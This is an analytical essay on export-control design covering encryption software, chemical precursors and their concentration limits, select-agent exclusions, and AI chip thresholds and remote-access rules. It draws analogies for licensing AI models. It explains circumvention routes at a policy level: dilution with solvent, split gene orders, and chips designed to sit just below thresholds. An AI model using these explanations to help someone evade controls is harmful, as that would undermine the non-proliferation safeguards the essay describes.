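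A licensor can check many of the answers. For a standard algorithm, a given key and input must produce one known output, so a tester can confirm that the program does what its maker claims. Anyone with the equipment can measure encrypted throughput. An algorithm that the maker left off the form or a hidden weakness in the keys is harder to rule out, and for those BIS relies on the exporter's honesty and on its power to request more information.

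The system also handles constant updates because BIS no longer reviews most of them. Mass-market products leave the strict entries, and exporters report level (b)(1) products after the fact and file nothing for patches. BIS still requires prior review for a few items in which the government has a strong interest, such as code-breaking tools. This keeps the workload manageable but relies on exporters to notice when a product has moved up a level.

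### What publication did to control

If the aim is to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and criminals, the system has largely failed. Anyone abroad can download and compile published source code and get encryption as strong as that in many products that require a classification request. The government controlled encryption software because it can encrypt. Published code can do this equally well, but its legal status depends on who can obtain it rather than on its function.

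Once software is published, the licensor also can no longer track what happens to it. ENC's sales reports exclude items that users obtain by "free and anonymous download", since the exporter has no buyer to name. They also exclude foreign products that developers make by bundling or compiling source code. A programmer in another country can add an algorithm to a published library and distribute the new version without BIS learning of it.

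The argument for the exemption is that control would not work. BIS can't recall a file from every computer that holds a copy, and a licence requirement would burden American developers while foreign ones went on publishing. This argument is persuasive for code that is already public but weaker for unpublished code, because the exemption lets the author decide whether to end control irreversibly. The difference is small for standard encryption, since equivalent code is available from many sources. It would be larger for something that only a few organisations knew how to make.

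The controls still have limited benefits. The government learns from classification requests and sales reports which sensitive products are on the market and who buys many of them. The licence requirements also slow sales of specialised equipment that cannot be downloaded.

### What AI models share with encryption software

Like encryption software, AI models are easy to copy, change often, end up inside many products and are hard to withdraw once published. BIS made a similar exception for published models in its January 2025 entry on model weights, which covered only closed-weight models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS formally rescinded that entry in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

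The rule on open cryptographic interfaces could apply fairly well to AI models. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model, or connect it to tools of their choice, also lets them add functions that the developer never described. A licensor could put such a model in a higher tier because of that access, without waiting to see what customers add.

The rest of the system depends on functions that someone can list, and a general-purpose model has no such list. Its developer can report the architecture, the training compute and perhaps the training data, but none of these shows whether the model can help a chemist make a nerve agent. Developers add encryption algorithms deliberately, and the additions are visible in the code. Fine-tuning, however, changes many weights at once and may improve an ability that nobody set out to improve. The developer of a fine-tuned model could not honestly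 certify, as the toolkit company did, that nothing else had changed unless it had tested for everything else.

AI models are also harder to test than ciphers. A cipher's output is either right or wrong, but a model's answer varies with the wording of the question, and a model that refuses one request may answer a better-worded one. This difficulty would also make the exemption for patches risky, since an "update" may be anything from a corrected date format to a large gain in ability.

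A narrow model, such as one that only reads X-rays, would fit BIS's primary-function test much better. It is like the literacy laptop, which stays outside the entry because its design confines it to one use. A general-purpose model with instructions to discuss only homework is a doubtful case. Its purpose is narrow, but a user who gets around the instructions can use it as a general-purpose model.

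## Chemical mixtures and altered organisms: concentration limits and restored virulence

The same chemical can go into a pesticide or a nerve agent, and the same virus can serve vaccine research or a weapons programme, so a licensor cannot classify either by its main purpose. The rules usually classify a chemical mixture by the percentage of its weight that a listed chemical makes up. US laboratory rules can exempt a weakened organism if it no longer poses a severe threat, but the exemption ends if someone makes the organism dangerous again.

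### The 30% limit

Governments coordinate these controls through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that Australia started in 1985 after the United Nations found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. The Australia Group's *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) covers 91 precursors, which are chemicals that a weapons maker could turn into a toxic agent. The controls apply to every chemical with the same structural formula as a listed precursor, whatever its name or registry number.

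The list itself gives no minimum concentration, but the US version, ECCN 1C350, covers a mixture if at least one listed chemical makes up 30% or more of its weight, according to the eCFR. The United States adopted that figure in 2001, after an Australia Group decision the previous October. The earlier limit was 25%, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (2001). The limit applies to each chemical separately, so a mixture with 25% each of two listed chemicals falls below it, although they make up half its weight.

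Here, a mixture is a product whose ingredients do not react with each other in normal storage. If they have reacted to form a new compound, the exporter classifies that compound, which needs a licence under this entry only if it is itself listed. The original chemical is no longer classified separately, just as a bearing built into a machine is not.

Several exceptions cover ordinary trade. Consumer goods packaged for retail sale are EAR99 if the listed chemical is a normal ingredient. Test kits for medicine or food safety fall under lighter entries if they hold no more than 300 grams of each listed chemical. Exporters can send samples to most destinations without a licence, up to 200 kg or one 55-gallon container of a chemical per recipient per year. Recipients may not resell the samples.

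The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, adds a second set of limits. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 holds those most closely tied to weapons, and Schedule 3 holds those that industry uses in large amounts. Since April 2000 members may not export Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the Convention. As the United States applies the treaty, low-concentration limits are stricter for the more dangerous schedules:

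- Schedule 1 chemicals get no release under the 30% policy.
- For one toxic industrial chemical in Schedule 2, control begins above 1%.
- For Schedule 2 precursors, it begins above 10%.
- For Schedule 3 chemicals, it begins at 30%.

A mixture containing a Schedule 2 precursor from 1C350 can therefore fall into any of four classes:

| Precursor's share of the weight | Entry | Where the exporter needs a licence |
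|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 1C350 | Most countries outside the Australia Group |
| More than 10% but less than 30% | 1C395 | Countries outside the Convention, and a few under anti-terrorism controls |
| 10% or less | 1C995 | A few countries, mainly under anti-terrorism controls |
| Any share, as a normal ingredient of retail consumer goods | EAR99 | Usually none |

### Diluting a shipment

Suppose an exporter has 750 kg of a liquid that contains 300 kg of a Schedule 2 precursor, a share of 40%. The buyer is in a country that belongs to the Convention but not to the Australia Group, so the exporter needs a licence. Adding solvent lowers the share, but the buyer still gets 300 kg of precursor. With 350 kg of added solvent, the shipment weighs 1,100 kg, the share falls to about 27%, and the licence requirement under 1C350 no longer applies. With enough solvent to bring the total to 3,000 kg,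 the share would be 10%, and most countries outside the Convention could also receive the mixture without a licence.

From 1994, US rules required exporters to leave out the solvent when they calculated a precursor's share of a mixture, so adding solvent could not lower that share. The Bureau of Export Administration switched to total weight in *Revision To ECCN 1C350 (Mixtures)* (1998) because exporters and other governments had found the old method hard to apply. In the notice's example, a mixture of 11% precursor, 39% other chemicals and 50% solvent would have counted as 22% precursor under the old method. The Bureau expected the change to reduce licence applications by about 100 a year and said it would not compromise non-proliferation.

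The current entry deals with dilution by forbidding exporters from adding a chemical "for the sole purpose of circumventing" the regulations. If the exporter in the example added solvent only to get below 30%, the exporter broke that rule. But the word "sole" makes the rule hard to enforce, because companies also add solvents for ordinary reasons, such as safe transport, and an exporter who had one can cite it.

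End-use controls apply at any concentration, so an exporter who knows that the buyer will make chemical weapons needs a licence even for a 1% solution. These controls don't cover the sale if the exporter is unaware of the buyer's plans.

Neither provision limits the total quantity of precursor a buyer can receive in diluted form. The exception for samples has a yearly limit in kilograms, which 300 kg would exceed, but an exporter whose mixture is below 30% doesn't need that exception. Concentration is a reasonable measure of how much work a buyer would face in recovering the chemical, but a poor measure of how much harm the recovered chemical could do. For the buyer in the example, one tonne at 31% needs a licence because it contains too much of the chemical to count as a sample, while ten tonnes at 29% do not need one. The advantage of a percentage limit is that a laboratory can check it,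 and two laboratories should get the same result.

### Genes and modified organisms

A weight limit would be useless for organisms, since a recipient can grow more from a tiny sample. Entry 1C351 therefore covers listed pathogens and toxins "regardless of quantity or attenuation" (weakening). It excludes vaccines, which have a separate entry with lighter controls.

ECCN 1C353 extends control to parts of organisms and to organisms that contain those parts. It covers genetic elements, such as genomes and other pieces of genetic material, whether they come from nature or a chemical synthesiser. It also covers genetically modified organisms that contain controlled genes. The test depends on where a gene comes from:

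- A gene specific to a listed virus is under control whatever it does.
- A gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus is under control only if it is a significant hazard in itself or through its products, or could give another organism the ability to cause disease or increase that ability.
- Genetic material that codes for a listed toxin, or for a subunit of one, is under control.

The virus rule works like the see-through rule for munitions. A harmless organism that carries one gene specific to a listed virus needs a licence because of that gene. For bacteria, a gene's origin only brings it into consideration, and its function determines whether a licence is needed. *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (Federal Register, 2023) made explicit that the virus provision also covers translated products, the proteins a cell makes from a gene.

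These tests don't specify how much of a gene's sequence must be present for it to count as the gene. In a September 2023 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security declined to set a minimum length, because some genes still work after losing much of their sequence and others fail after a single change. The Bureau instead presumes that the product works unless the exporter has "conclusive evidence demonstrating a loss of function".

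Under that presumption, a fragment containing three-quarters of a controlled gene needs a licence unless someone has shown that it does not work. A sequence only 60% similar to a controlled protein also needs a licence if that protein is its closest match. A full-length gene known to have no biological function is classified as EAR99.

The opinion also covers a customer who orders a controlled gene in short pieces that need no licence individually and says it will assemble them. BIS calls this a red flag, its term for a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before shipping. The supplier should ask for a documented business reason and, if the customer has none, refuse the order or apply for a licence. Deliberately splitting an order to avoid the licence is itself a violation. This is stronger protection than the clause on solvents because it requires the supplier to get an explanation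 before the sale instead of requiring the government to prove a motive afterwards.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA also screen orders under separate federal guidance. The 2010 guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which the BIS opinion discusses, recommended looking for matches across stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace a federal screening framework issued in 2024.

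The United States also created a control for software, ECCN 2D352, after an Australia Group decision in May 2021, according to the Federal Register. Without naming any organism, the entry covers programs for DNA-synthesis machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data.

### How a weakened strain is released

Export rules apply when an organism leaves the country. Inside the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program decides who may possess, use or transfer the most dangerous organisms and toxins, called select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the program with the Department of Agriculture. To be on the HHS list, an agent must have the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety.

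Section 73.3, published in the eCFR as *HHS select agents and toxins*, excludes an agent from its controls if a laboratory has killed it by a validated procedure and a test confirms that nothing viable remains. The rule for military scrap is similar, since the scrap has to be beyond restoration.

A weakened strain is still alive, and the programme treats it differently. Its holder can ask HHS in writing to exclude it from the rules, and must include scientific evidence. If HHS determines that the strain does not pose a severe threat, it grants the exclusion, notifies the applicant and publishes the exclusion. A rejected applicant can ask for reconsideration. The same procedure applies to a toxin modified to be less potent.

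For weakened SARS viruses, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of SARS‑CoV/SARS‑CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses* calls for both a documented history of not causing disease in people or relevant animals and defined genetic alterations known to reduce virulence. Virulence is the ability to cause serious disease.

An excluded strain becomes subject to the rules again if "any manipulation" restores or enhances its virulence. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, all the provisions then apply, including the requirement to get approval before certain restricted experiments.

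The exclusion lapses when virulence is restored because HHS based it on a finding about one weakened strain, and that finding is no longer true. If the exclusion did not lapse, a laboratory could legally obtain an excluded strain and then hold a dangerous one made from it under the same exclusion.

The condition takes effect without a new decision by HHS, so the strain does not stay excluded while officials review it. It depends on the result rather than the method, so the regulation doesn't have to list every possible change. It also doesn't depend on intent, so a scientist who alters a strain for another purpose and accidentally restores its virulence still has a select agent.

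The rule is hard to enforce because HHS doesn't automatically learn when someone alters an excluded strain, and the laboratory may not be registered, since holding an excluded strain doesn't require it. Enforcement therefore depends on the holder recognising that virulence has returned and reporting it.

BIS does not accept these exclusions for exports. Under the notes to 1C351 and 1C353, a weakened strain stays under control even if CDC has excluded it. A laboratory in Atlanta can therefore be free to use a strain that it needs a licence to send abroad. BIS's caution is understandable, because an American agency can inspect a domestic laboratory and stop its work but has much less power over a foreign one.

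### The SARS chimera rule of 2021

A gap in the select-agent rules would have allowed a laboratory to put a gene from SARS-CoV, the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, into SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19, without the programme's approval. Only SARS-CoV was a select agent. The rules covered genetic material that could produce an infectious form of a listed virus, which generally means most of its genome, but not a single gene in isolation.

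On 17 November 2021, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) added chimeric viruses made by deliberately adding SARS-CoV virulence factors to SARS-CoV-2 to the select agent list. CDC feared that such a virus could spread like SARS-CoV-2 and be as harmful as SARS-CoV. The rule took effect the same day, before public comment. CDC justified this by saying that nobody oversaw these experiments and that it could not predict how infectious or virulent the resulting viruses would be.

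CDC thus presumed that the chimeras belonged on the list, without first measuring what any of them could do. Under the exclusion procedure, a laboratory that can show its chimera is weakened can ask for it to be released from the listing. The programme must also approve the experiments in advance, and its guidance on chimeras applies this requirement whether virulence factors are moved from SARS-CoV into SARS-CoV-2 or from SARS-CoV-2 into SARS-CoV.

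CDC answered the three comments it received in the final rule in the Federal Register (2023). One academic argued that existing guidance already covered chimeras, and that adding agents step by step would slow research and leave the public less prepared for disease. CDC replied that the guidance had no legal force and covered only genetic material already under regulation. The objection about research is harder to assess. No laboratory had applied to work with the chimeras by September 2022, perhaps because none wanted to or because the rule deterred them. CDC estimated a first-year cost of about $79,000 for a medium-sized institute new to the programme, but a laboratory already registered would spend only about $67 on the paperwork.

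The other two commenters wanted clearer definitions of "virulence factor" and "chimera". CDC defined virulence factors as genes or gene modifications associated with virulence. It published separate guidance with examples, but a researcher still has to judge whether a particular gene qualifies.

The chimera entry was still in force in August 2026. The most recent change to the section came from HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, a periodic review of the list that took effect on 16 January 2025. HHS left other proposed changes to the select-agent regulations for a separate rule.

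### Names or functions

Critics argue that such lists miss new combinations because officials can only name what they have already thought of. The chimera rule supports this argument, since CDC needed it to cover a combination of two well-known viruses, one of which was already on the list. The rule covers only that pair, so a gene from another listed virus placed in another unlisted one could raise the same problem. ECCN 1C353 would control the gene's export, but it does not regulate work inside the country.

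The alternative is to control any organism that has a stated dangerous property, whatever its name. US law already does this in part. The Munitions List covers certain genetically modified agents if the change is known or "reasonably expected" to help them last longer in the open or defeat detection, immunity or medical treatment, according to the University of Alabama's *Chemical Agents*. A second condition limits which micro-organisms and toxins the entry covers, so the control still depends partly on a list.

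A purely functional rule would require scientists to predict what a new organism could do before making it, and in 2021 CDC said that it could not make that prediction for the chimeras. Laboratories trying to comply would also find it harder to know whether they needed permission. A name on a list gives them a clear answer, which matters when a mistake is an offence. The bacterial provision in 1C353 is a workable compromise because its list of names limits how many genes anyone has to examine, and its test of function exempts the harmless ones.

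### Dilution and weakening in AI models

Concentration limits would work poorly for AI models. When a chemist dilutes a precursor to 10%, each kilogram of the mixture contains 100 grams of it. But when a developer merges models by averaging their parameters and gives one parent model 10% of the weight, the merged model might have nearly all of that parent's ability to help with a dangerous task, or none of it. A licensing authority could therefore verify the percentage exactly and still put the merged model in the wrong tier.

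Conditional release is more promising because it depends on the derivative's properties rather than its ingredients. A licensor could place a model in a lower tier after finding that it cannot give serious help with, for example, chemical weapons, on the condition that any change restoring that ability ends the release. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose would end the release if it restored the ability, just as an accidental return of virulence does for an altered organism.

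The licensor would first need to know whether the model had lost the ability. Safeguards may leave the ability in place, so a model that relies on them is closer to a virulent strain in a locked freezer than to a weakened one. This distinction matters for models such as Claude Fable 5, which was released with safeguards and later came under restrictions. Under the standard for SARS viruses, the developer would have to identify a change known to remove the ability and show that the model no longer has it.

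Someone would also have to notice when the ability returned. Excluded strains are mostly kept in laboratories whose staff understand what they are altering, but a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model may be unable to test what else has changed. The model's exclusion from controls would legally end as soon as the ability returned, but the altered model could keep circulating until someone with a suitable test examined it.

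## AI chips: redesigned products, presumed classifications and pooled computing power

Like the exporter with the solvent, a chip designer can lower one measured quantity until the product falls just outside the control list. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has done this repeatedly for Chinese customers since 2022. BIS responded by changing what it measured. It later began presuming that certain chips were on the list, and in November 2026 it began adding up the computing power of chips that customers rent rather than own.

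### The 2022 limits and the chips designed around them

On 7 October 2022 BIS created ECCN 3A090, an entry for advanced chips bound for China. The entry covered only chips that met two thresholds. A chip's computing score, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

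Nvidia's A100 had an AI computing score of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 had a score of 15,832 and a speed of 900. For China, Nvidia introduced the A800 and the H800, which kept the scores of the originals but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Because of this slower speed, the H800 stayed off the list even though its score was more than three times the limit.

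Slower links reduce efficiency somewhat, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits were "nearly comparable" for training AI models, as it recalled in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

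### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry in October 2023. BIS dropped interconnect speed and adopted performance density in its place, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. The entry now uses two formulas:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

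Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations, which are the basic step of AI calculations, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only dies made with advanced, non-planar transistors count towards the area.

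The H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.45.

The entry has two parts:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

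Mondaq places chips in 3A090.b in a "gray zone", where the exporter must notify BIS before shipping and BIS can then demand a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, get lighter treatment if their TPP is below 4,800.

The density threshold is meant to stop designers from avoiding controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but the density would still be 19.45 and all four would fall under 3A090.a. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten chips, with a TPP of 1,583 each, to get them off the list, and the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips. A designer can also lower the density, but only by wasting silicon.

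| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 entry | October 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Listed | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | Not listed | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.45 | Listed | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.45 | Not listed | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.91 | Not listed | Not listed |

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the new formulas. Its TPP is 32 points below the lowest limit that could apply at its density. To get there, Nvidia cut the computing power to about 15% of the H100's, but it kept the fast interconnect, which BIS no longer measured, and gave the chip faster memory than the H100 has. The H20 was a poor chip for training but a good one for running finished models, where memory speed matters a great deal because the chip has to read the model's weights again and again as it writes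 an answer.

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS imposed this requirement through an is-informed letter, so the control list itself did not change. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). By July the company said the government had promised it licences.

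The threshold therefore changed Nvidia's products, and each change made them worse in some way for Chinese buyers. The 2023 formulas closed the gap that had allowed the A800 and H800, but no threshold can stop a designer from improving whatever the formula leaves out. BIS took a year to restrict the H800, and about 18 months passed between the new formulas and the letter about the H20.

### Where H20 and H200 licences stand

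The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same TPP, which is far above the 3A090.a threshold. Under the 2023 rule, BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for shipping such chips to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review without changing the chip's classification.

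The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,919. In this case the government seems to have set the limit to fit existing products. It also now considers memory bandwidth, which the 2023 formulas did not include.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on these sales. Nvidia's sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and buyers must follow export compliance procedures. Chips that enter the United States on their way to China incur a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for industry and security, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology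 ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials also hoped the sales would slow China's push to make its own chips.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to Reuters, as cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The Chinese government was less willing to let the chips in, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for its permission to enter the mainland.

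On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. The Hopper chip family includes the H20 and H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, and Kress gave no reason for stopping, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). At the end of 2026 a licence for an H200 is legally available, even though Nvidia isn't shipping the chip to China. Washington never approved the newer Blackwell chips.

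### Chips presumed to be on the list

A threshold works only if someone can measure the product honestly. Nvidia publishes its specifications, but many chips come from designers who own no factory and hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry is the exporter, and it may have to rely on the customer to tell it what the chip can do.

BIS first responded in October 2023 by adding a red flag for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. By January 2025 the agency had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package several of them into one more powerful product. Some contracts prohibited the foundry from analysing the design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out a chip's performance.

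The rule that BIS issued that month therefore reversed the burden of proof. It applies to logic chips made with processes of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or a packaging company exports one, the law presumes that it falls under 3A090.a and that the designer intended it for data centres. The January 2025 version gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

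- The designer is "approved", meaning that it is on a BIS list that began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony, or it is "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies makes the same attestation.

An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and let the foundry report its details to BIS. Under the 2025 text, a designer wanting this status after 13 April 2026 must also have applied for approval, and the status lapses 180 days after the application.

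These routes all rely on facts that the companies handling the chip can check themselves, a deliberate move by BIS away from measuring TPP. A foundry knows which process it used and can establish the transistor count with the packaging company.

BIS narrowed the routes in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule of 19 November 2026 that also removed the entry on model weights. The two transistor-count routes are no longer available if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in certain countries, according to the National Law Review (2026). These are the countries in the groups that raise national-security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised. The rule also requires a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the chip was made for a designer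 that is neither approved nor authorised.

Suppose a small firm in Singapore has a camera chip with 10 billion transistors, made on a 7-nanometre process. In October 2026 the foundry could overcome the presumption by packaging the chip and attesting to its transistor count. In December that attestation has no effect. The firm can't become authorised because Singapore isn't an eligible country, so either the firm needs approval or the foundry needs a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to Israeli designers of advanced chips, who are in a similar position and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

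The presumption reduces the reliance on customers who have a reason to lie when classifying their own chips, and it works even if the foundry never learns a chip's real performance. But it hurts honest designers in countries that don't qualify, who can't clear a harmless chip by showing how slow it is. It also leaves BIS dependent on the companies it has approved. A licensor of AI models could copy the method by presuming that a derivative of a dangerous parent model is dangerous unless it comes from a vetted developer. The licensor would still need facts that someone other than the applicant can check, and a model has no obvious equivalent of a chip's manufacturing process.

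### Adding up rented chips

A company that cannot buy 1,000 H100s can rent them. The rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China from 2022, and to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere from October 2023. They arguably did not stop those companies from using chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains. The chips were unmodified, and the data centre's operator could be a lawful buyer.

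The November 2026 rule deals with this through a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

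Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them are within the 12,000,000 TPP limit and the 758th exceeds it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure, about 95 servers of eight chips each. Only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence.

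The limit applies to one data centre or to "linked data centres", separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole. A digital link is enough. For H100s rented to Chinese companies, the results are as follows:

| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One site rents out 757 H100s | 11,984,824 | No |
| The same site rents out one more | 12,000,656 | Yes |
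| One site rents 76 H100s to each of ten companies | 12,032,320 | Yes |
| Two linked sites rent out 400 each | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| Two unlinked sites rent out 400 each | 6,332,800 at each | No |

The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese companies to pass the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips at that point, even if they had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule provides no de minimis relief, so a covered American chip still counts after a foreign company has built it into its own server. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

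An exporter has to collect information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The control also covers intermediaries, such as a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company.

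Aggregation repairs a defect that no chip-by-chip classification could, because the thing BIS worries about is the total computing power at someone's disposal. Several gaps remain:

- Data centres inside the United States are outside the control, since chips installed there have not left the country.
- Systems used only to rank or recommend products and content are exempt if the exporter reports them to BIS.
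- The control covers listed chips and equipment, so a hall full of H20s would apparently not trigger it, even though 5,068 of them together exceed 12,000,000 TPP.
- Two unlinked sites can each stay below the limit, and a customer can divide its work between them if the parts do not need to communicate much.
- The limit applies to capacity and not to time. A company that rented 757 H100s for a year and used them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would get about 9 × 10^24 operations, and twice that in two years.

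BIS has a second test that covers some small sites. BIS now interprets a 2023 provision as requiring a licence when a company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to one Chinese firm is far below 12,000,000 TPP but would meet that test.

### The case for the November rule and the objections to it

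The argument for the remote-access rule is that banning a company from buying chips achieves little if it can rent them in a nearby country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as sales to China became harder. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that remote access should not be a way around restrictions on physical shipments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the bureau's aim of making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

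BIS also thinks chips are too likely to be diverted in some places. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of use, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight add that the United Arab Emirates now has a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

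Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has the power to do all of this. WilmerHale points out that the agency used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but the bill has not become law. The objection is weaker against the licence for shipping chips to a data centre, because export law has always covered shipping goods, than against requiring existing data centres to get a licence to keep serving customers. WilmerHale could find no stated prohibition in the regulations to support that second requirement.

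The complaint about fairness concerns the older provision, which BIS says has covered majority remote users since 2023. BIS also says that companies in breach should report themselves. Many operators had read the provision differently, and the National Law Review article mocks the agency for announcing a ban that had supposedly existed all along.

Commenting on the earlier controls, the SIA (2024), the American chip industry's trade association, argued that overseas markets bring in more than 80% of US chip sales and pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress said that the rule would not affect total revenue because Nvidia has a backlog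 of orders. Both could be right while demand exceeds supply, since chips that one customer can't buy will go to another. The industry's argument would be stronger if supply caught up with demand, or if Chinese chips became good enough to win customers in the countries that now need licences.

Businesses had objected, more practically, that few people could understand the 2022 rule and that cautious companies would stop legal sales as well. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations in 2023. It refused to give companies much longer to adapt, because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, with comments due by 19 January 2027.

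Whatever the rule's legal fate, its central step of adding up computing power makes technical sense because that power is roughly additive. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each can do about as much work as one site with 800, minus any performance lost to the link. A licensor can't add up AI models in the same way, because figures for two separate models aren't enough to determine what they can do together.

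## Model weights on a control list: the US entry of 2025 and the Chinese draft of 2026

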